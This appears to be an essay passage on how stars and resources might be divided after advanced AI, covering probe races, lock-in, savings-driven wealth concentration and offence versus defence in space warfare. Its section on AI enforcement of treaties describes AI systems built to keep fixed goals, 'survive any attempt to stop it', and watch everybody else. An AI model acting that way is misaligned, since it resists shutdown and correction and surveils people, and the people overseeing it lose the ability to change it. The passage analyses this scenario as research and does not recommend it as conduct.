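The figures include spare probes, two per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, where hitting a speck of dust would destroy a probe. They are based on a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's output and guns that are 50% efficient. By the same method, sending one fusion probe to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would take about six weeks of the swarm's output. This estimate leaves out the dust inside the galaxy, which is much denser than the dust between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg think the probes might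 need a few staging posts to get through it.

A leader's advantage depends heavily on the size of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak, and 500 tonnes because a 1980 design using conservative technology weighed that much. With the small replicator, a leader that finished its swarm a week early could power every intergalactic launch before its rivals could start. With the large one, the launches would take centuries or millennia, so a laggard would have time to build its own swarm and aim at places the leader had not yet reached.

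Faster probes can reach more galaxies because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too quickly for slow probes to catch. A leader that hurried to launch fission probes could reach fewer than 3% of the galaxies available to a laggard with antimatter rockets. The laggard would also overtake the leader's probes on the way to most of the galaxies the leader could reach.

Stone argues that this would probably be settled in the Solar System. Without a swarm, reaching even the nearest star in much less than a century is extremely difficult. Lasers could push a light craft there faster, but whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy could block the beam or launch quicker craft afterwards. An actor that stayed in the Solar System could therefore stop or overtake one that headed straight for the stars. This argument is convincing if the swarm has a single owner. If several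 owners each held a few per cent of the Sun's output, each could still take only days or weeks to launch small probes to every reachable galaxy, and the race would start again.

### The race at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, uses a selection argument to predict how such a race would unfold, without assuming anything about what future civilisations want. When nothing can travel faster than light, those at the edge of the expanding region are the descendants of whoever moved outwards fastest. Groups that stop to enjoy or conserve what they find may be far more numerous, but they fall behind the edge and no longer affect what happens there.

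Small differences in behaviour add up. If two groups travel at half the speed of light between stars five light-years apart, each journey takes ten years. Suppose one group spends ten years at every star building its next ships, and the other spends twenty. After a thousand years, the first has spread 250 light-years and the second 167. The hastier group has covered 3.4 times the volume, so the frontier fills up with hasty people even if nobody prefers haste.

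In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes the settlers as "seeds" that grow at one oasis of resources until they can send new seeds to the next. He assumes that this cycle is destructive, in that the resources it uses cannot quickly serve another purpose. Racing would then use up some of the resources that the settlers were competing for. A single owner could travel more slowly and waste less, while competing owners would each have to use large amounts of resources to avoid losing the next star to a rival that did.

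Hanson's assumptions fit badly with Armstrong and Sandberg's. His selection effect needs many generations of settlers, each launching the next, and he assumes that interstellar travel is neither too hard nor too easy. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight from the Sun to their targets and need only two or three stages to reach everything. Selection would then have almost no time to work, and the wishes of whoever controlled the first launches would matter far more than the habits of people at the frontier. The small replicator therefore helps the first mover both by making the launches quick and by leaving few later steps at which anyone else could get ahead.

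## Whether shares would stay fixed after technological maturity

Suppose technology has stopped improving and every star within reach has an owner. Each actor's share of output then matches its share of resources. Those shares will stay fixed only if no owner sells resources or loses them in war, and all owners use them up at the same rate. Small changes that hardly matter over a few decades could add up over the roughly five billion years that the Sun will keep shining. An owner that lost 0.001% of its holdings a year would have less than half left after 70,000 years.

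### The case for a permanent division

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the first division of star systems could last indefinitely. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but at technological maturity there would be none left to make. Conquest has also brought change, but it would largely stop under defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, because even a weak owner could then keep its stars.

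MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. At maturity, neither side could develop new military technology, so defence dominance would be permanent, but so would an advantage for attackers.

If defenders do have the advantage, the way people first divide the stars matters a great deal, because finders-keepers or an auction would make an early lead in power or wealth permanent. Governments could agree on a fairer division, but MacAskill warns that a badly designed one would also last. He accepts that owners might later trade or give away some of their stars, but expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first.

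He also expects fewer upheavals inside each state, partly because rulers might no longer age. The evidence that death limits political power is mixed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

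### How AI could enforce a division

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that once AI can do everything a person can, people could build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One such institution might enforce a treaty on who owns which stars. It would have to preserve the treaty's terms, keep enforcement as its goal, and survive any attempt to stop it.

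Remembering is the easy part, because computers can store many copies of a text and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at a given point in the text, the majority of three copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The institution could also store a complete AI that had discussed the treaty at length with the people who wrote it, and consult it about cases they hadn't foreseen. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

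It is harder to make sure that the AI systems never change their goals, because they would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change what they wanted. As a check, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this step than of the others. They know of no convincing objection, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether anyone would choose to build such a society.

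In their argument about survival, they assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could run enough loyal AI systems to watch everybody else. Several independent powers would instead need a treaty built into each side's AI, as MacAskill suggests, and distance would make compliance hard to verify. A report of a violation would take more than four years to arrive from the nearest star and tens of thousands of years from the far side of the galaxy. The enforcing AI would therefore have to be present in every star system from the start.

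A treaty could also last forever without fixing anyone's share. For example, a treaty that banned conquest but allowed sales would still let ownership change.

Nobody would have to make such an arrangement permanent at the outset. A government could use each secure period to secure another twice as long, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Starting from ten years, 27 periods cover a billion years. If the government had a 1% chance of losing control in each period, it would have a 76% chance of lasting that long. With a 10% chance of losing control in each period, its chance of lasting would fall to 6%. If the periods stayed at ten years, a billion years would contain 100 million of them, and even a one-in-a-million risk in each would almost certainly end the arrangement.

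*AGI and Lock-in* adds that a gradual approach is easier to begin because the founders don't have to commit all the resources, have all the necessary technology or decide exactly what they want to preserve at the start. Countries that would never sign a permanent division of the Solar System might agree to respect each other's claims for twenty years, then find it convenient to renew the agreement.

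### Patience and the concentration of wealth

Even if property were secure, shares could change because some owners save more than others. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differed in patience, the most patient would eventually own all the capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that live forever and cannot borrow against their future wages.

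In Becker's model, each household has a fixed rate of impatience, which is the yearly return it needs to postpone spending. Suppose one household needs 3% and another needs 5%. If capital pays 4%, the first saves and the second spends its savings. As capital accumulates, its return falls, because each additional machine is less useful when the number of workers stays the same. The return settles at 3%, where the patient household is content to keep what it has. The other household still finds 3% too low, so it keeps spending until it has no capital left and lives on its wages.

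Automation would make this worse for the impatient household by taking away its wages. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the need for workers has so far limited inequality, since more machines raise wages and lower the return on capital. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears. Inequality would then stay constant only if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. They expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns, partly because small investors cannot buy shares in many of the fastest-growing private companies.

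Countries and blocs can differ in their saving too. Suppose two blocs start with equal holdings, earn the same return r on them, and can still claim more resources by building more collectors. A bloc that reinvests a fraction s of its income grows at s × r a year. By the time the thriftier bloc has grown by a factor G, the ratio between them is

G^(1 − s₂/s₁)

where s₁ is the thriftier bloc's saving rate and s₂ is the other's. The return r cancels out, so a faster-growing economy reaches the same division sooner. If the thriftier bloc reinvests half its income, the results are:

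| The other bloc reinvests | Thriftier bloc's share after it has grown 100-fold | Share after it has grown a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 56% | 74% |
| 40% | 72% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 91% | 99.997% |

The Sun's whole output is roughly a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Over that much growth, a higher reinvestment rate can outweigh a large head start. A leader that began with nine tenths of the holdings and reinvested 40% would end up with only an eighth of the total if the laggard reinvested 50%. A leader that foresaw this could save more.

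In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an extreme case in which "locust-like" actors want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would reinvest everything, so anyone who wanted to use resources for something else would fall behind. Outside the Solar System this advantage would be smaller, because reinvesting more cannot make a ship travel faster than light.

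Differences in attitudes to risk could also change shares. Suppose an investment gains 80% or loses 50% each year with equal probability. Its average return is 15%, but someone who always invests everything will typically lose about 5% a year, because a gain followed by a loss leaves 1.8 × 0.5, or 90%, of the original sum. Someone who always invests three eighths of their wealth will typically gain almost 3% a year. The Kelly rule is to invest the fraction that maximises long-run growth, which here is three eighths. Trammell and Patel write that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

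### When nothing is left to claim

These calculations stop applying once every resource has an owner. Total holdings can no longer grow, so owners can gain more only by buying or taking resources from each other, and high savers cannot outgrow anyone who refuses to sell.

But impatient owners would have a reason to sell. Suppose a star's energy earns 100 units of income a year forever. An owner that wants a 5% return would value the star at 100/0.05, or 2,000 units, while a buyer content with 3% would value it at about 3,300. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, so the Ramsey–Becker result can still hold through trade. An owner that sold 0.1% of its remaining stars every year would have half of them left after about 700 years and 1% after about 4,600.

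Owners who wanted to prevent this could restrict what their successors do with the capital. Trammell and Patel expect more use of family trusts whose beneficiaries cannot spend it, and note that AI may be better than people at keeping such commitments. If every owner set up a trust like this, nobody would sell and shares would stay fixed. A government worried about concentration could instead require the biggest savers to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. American law already requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets annually, but Trammell and Patel note that this would hardly restrain a fund earning many times that.

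Population growth could also spread ownership. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* adds a stream of newcomers who arrive with no wealth to a model of this kind. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people still own everything or less patient people also keep some capital. It is unclear how much population growth would spread ownership in a fully automated world, where newcomers would have no wages to save and would depend on gifts, inheritances or public support.

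Even without trade, shares of the remaining resources would change if owners used them up at different speeds. A mature civilisation might extract hydrogen from its stars and store it as fuel. If two owners began with equal stocks, and one used 1% of what remained every million years while the other used 2%, the slower one would have 73% of the remaining fuel after 100 million years. It would have more left only because it had used less, but it might also have become the stronger military power.

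### War between actors with equal technology

When everyone has the same weapons, military strength depends on how many each side can build. A laggard that has caught up technologically may therefore still be unsafe. If the leader claimed 99.5% of the Sun's output while it was ahead, then at maturity it can build 199 times as many weapons as the laggard.

How dangerous this is depends on the relative cost of attack and defence. Suppose an attacker must spend m units of resources to overcome each unit that a defender spends, and both sides commit the same fraction of what they have. An actor with a share s of all resources can then hold out against everyone else combined if

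m × s > 1 − s, or s > 1 / (1 + m)

If attack and defence take equal resources, only an actor with more than half of all resources is safe from all the others combined. If attack takes ten times the resources of defence, a share of just over 9% is enough. The laggard with 0.5% of the Sun's output would need a ratio of attack to defence resources of more than 199 to 1. A state whose share was as small as Singapore's share of the world's land would need about 200,000 to 1.

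Without such an advantage, the larger side can win with relatively few losses. In a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side destroys enemy forces at a rate proportional to its own numbers. If 60 units fight 40 equally good ones until all 40 are destroyed, the larger side has √(60² − 40²), or about 45, left. It could use captured resources to replace the roughly 15 it lost.

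Alliances could protect actors with small shares for a while. The AI researcher Beren Millidge said in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025 that if someone is taking over, the others all band together to beat him. This works against a leader with 40% of all resources if the holders of the other 60% stay united, but it cannot work against a leader with 99.5%. The allies may also turn on one another afterwards, a danger Davidson also discusses for blocs that outgrow the rest of the world. If attacking took few resources, any majority could seize what the minority held, and shares might keep changing until one actor owned everything.

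An attack can succeed and still use more resources than it gains. If m is 10, an owner can make conquest unprofitable by spending more than a tenth of its territory's value on defence. Carlsmith's locust-like actors might attack anyway. They would also be hard to restrain by treaty, because in his example they enjoy building weapons, whereas ordinary rivals in an arms race would both prefer to spend less.

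### Attack and defence in space

Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours the defender, and their confidence surprises him. The main argument for their view is distance. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg gives the example of a missile fired at someone on Mars, which takes months to arrive and so gives the target time to move away.

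Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a more detailed analysis by Millidge, who imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each is home to a technologically mature civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars. The attacker has three main weapons.

The first is a laser. A galaxy's worth of solar collectors might focus 10³⁵ watts on a target the size of a planet, enough to blow the Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second. The target would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But the attacker would have to aim using old information. Light takes 2.5 million years to get here from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so someone there would be firing at where a target was five million years before the beam arrived. A target that has changed speed by even one metre per second, slow walking pace, will have moved a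 long way from its expected position by then:

| Attacker's position | Time from last sighting to impact | Distance from expected position |
|---|---|---|
| Other side of Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 2 km |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 km |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

The second weapon is a projectile that travels close to the speed of light and steers towards its target, but it arrives after the light from its launch. If it came from Andromeda at 90% of light speed, a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years' warning. The defender could make it miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly sideways. This would take far less energy than the attacker spent on accelerating it.

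The third is an invasion fleet, which would have to slow down before it arrived. Its engines would be visible for thousands of years, and the surviving ships would then face a defender with all its industry nearby.

Wiblin concludes that attackers would use more resources than they could gain, so the universe would probably become a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. This supports MacAskill's view, but it applies only to defenders who have prepared. Stars and planets follow predictable paths, so a laser in another galaxy could hit a Dyson swarm without warning. To be safe, a civilisation would have to take its stars apart and spread the fuel among billions of habitats that changed course at random. These habitats would use energy less efficiently than a swarm, so even a peaceful owner would have to accept lower output to be secure. The analysis also covers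 only weapons that people can already imagine, and a mature civilisation might have others.

The defender's advantage is weaker between neighbouring stars. A defender would have less than six months' warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, and a habitat would have to change course more often or more sharply to avoid a laser. Inside the Solar System, a large structure could hardly dodge at all. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* argues that space habitats there would be so fragile that war would leave every side worse off, much as nuclear war would. That might keep the peace, but it would not make defence dominant. An actor that can destroy its neighbour's habitats may be able to extort resources from it without fighting, especially if the neighbour is too small to threaten equal damage in return.

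Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in Earth orbit. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking favour the attacker. An article in The Space Review argues the opposite, applying Carl von Clausewitz's principle that defence is the stronger form of war. Satellites in low orbits are close together and easy to track, so neither argument applies well to other stars.

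Distance therefore protects owners least in the Solar System, where the first large division of resources would take place. A laggard that accepted a small share of the Sun's output might remain vulnerable to the leader until it had moved some of its people and industry to other stars, and the leader could refuse to let them leave.
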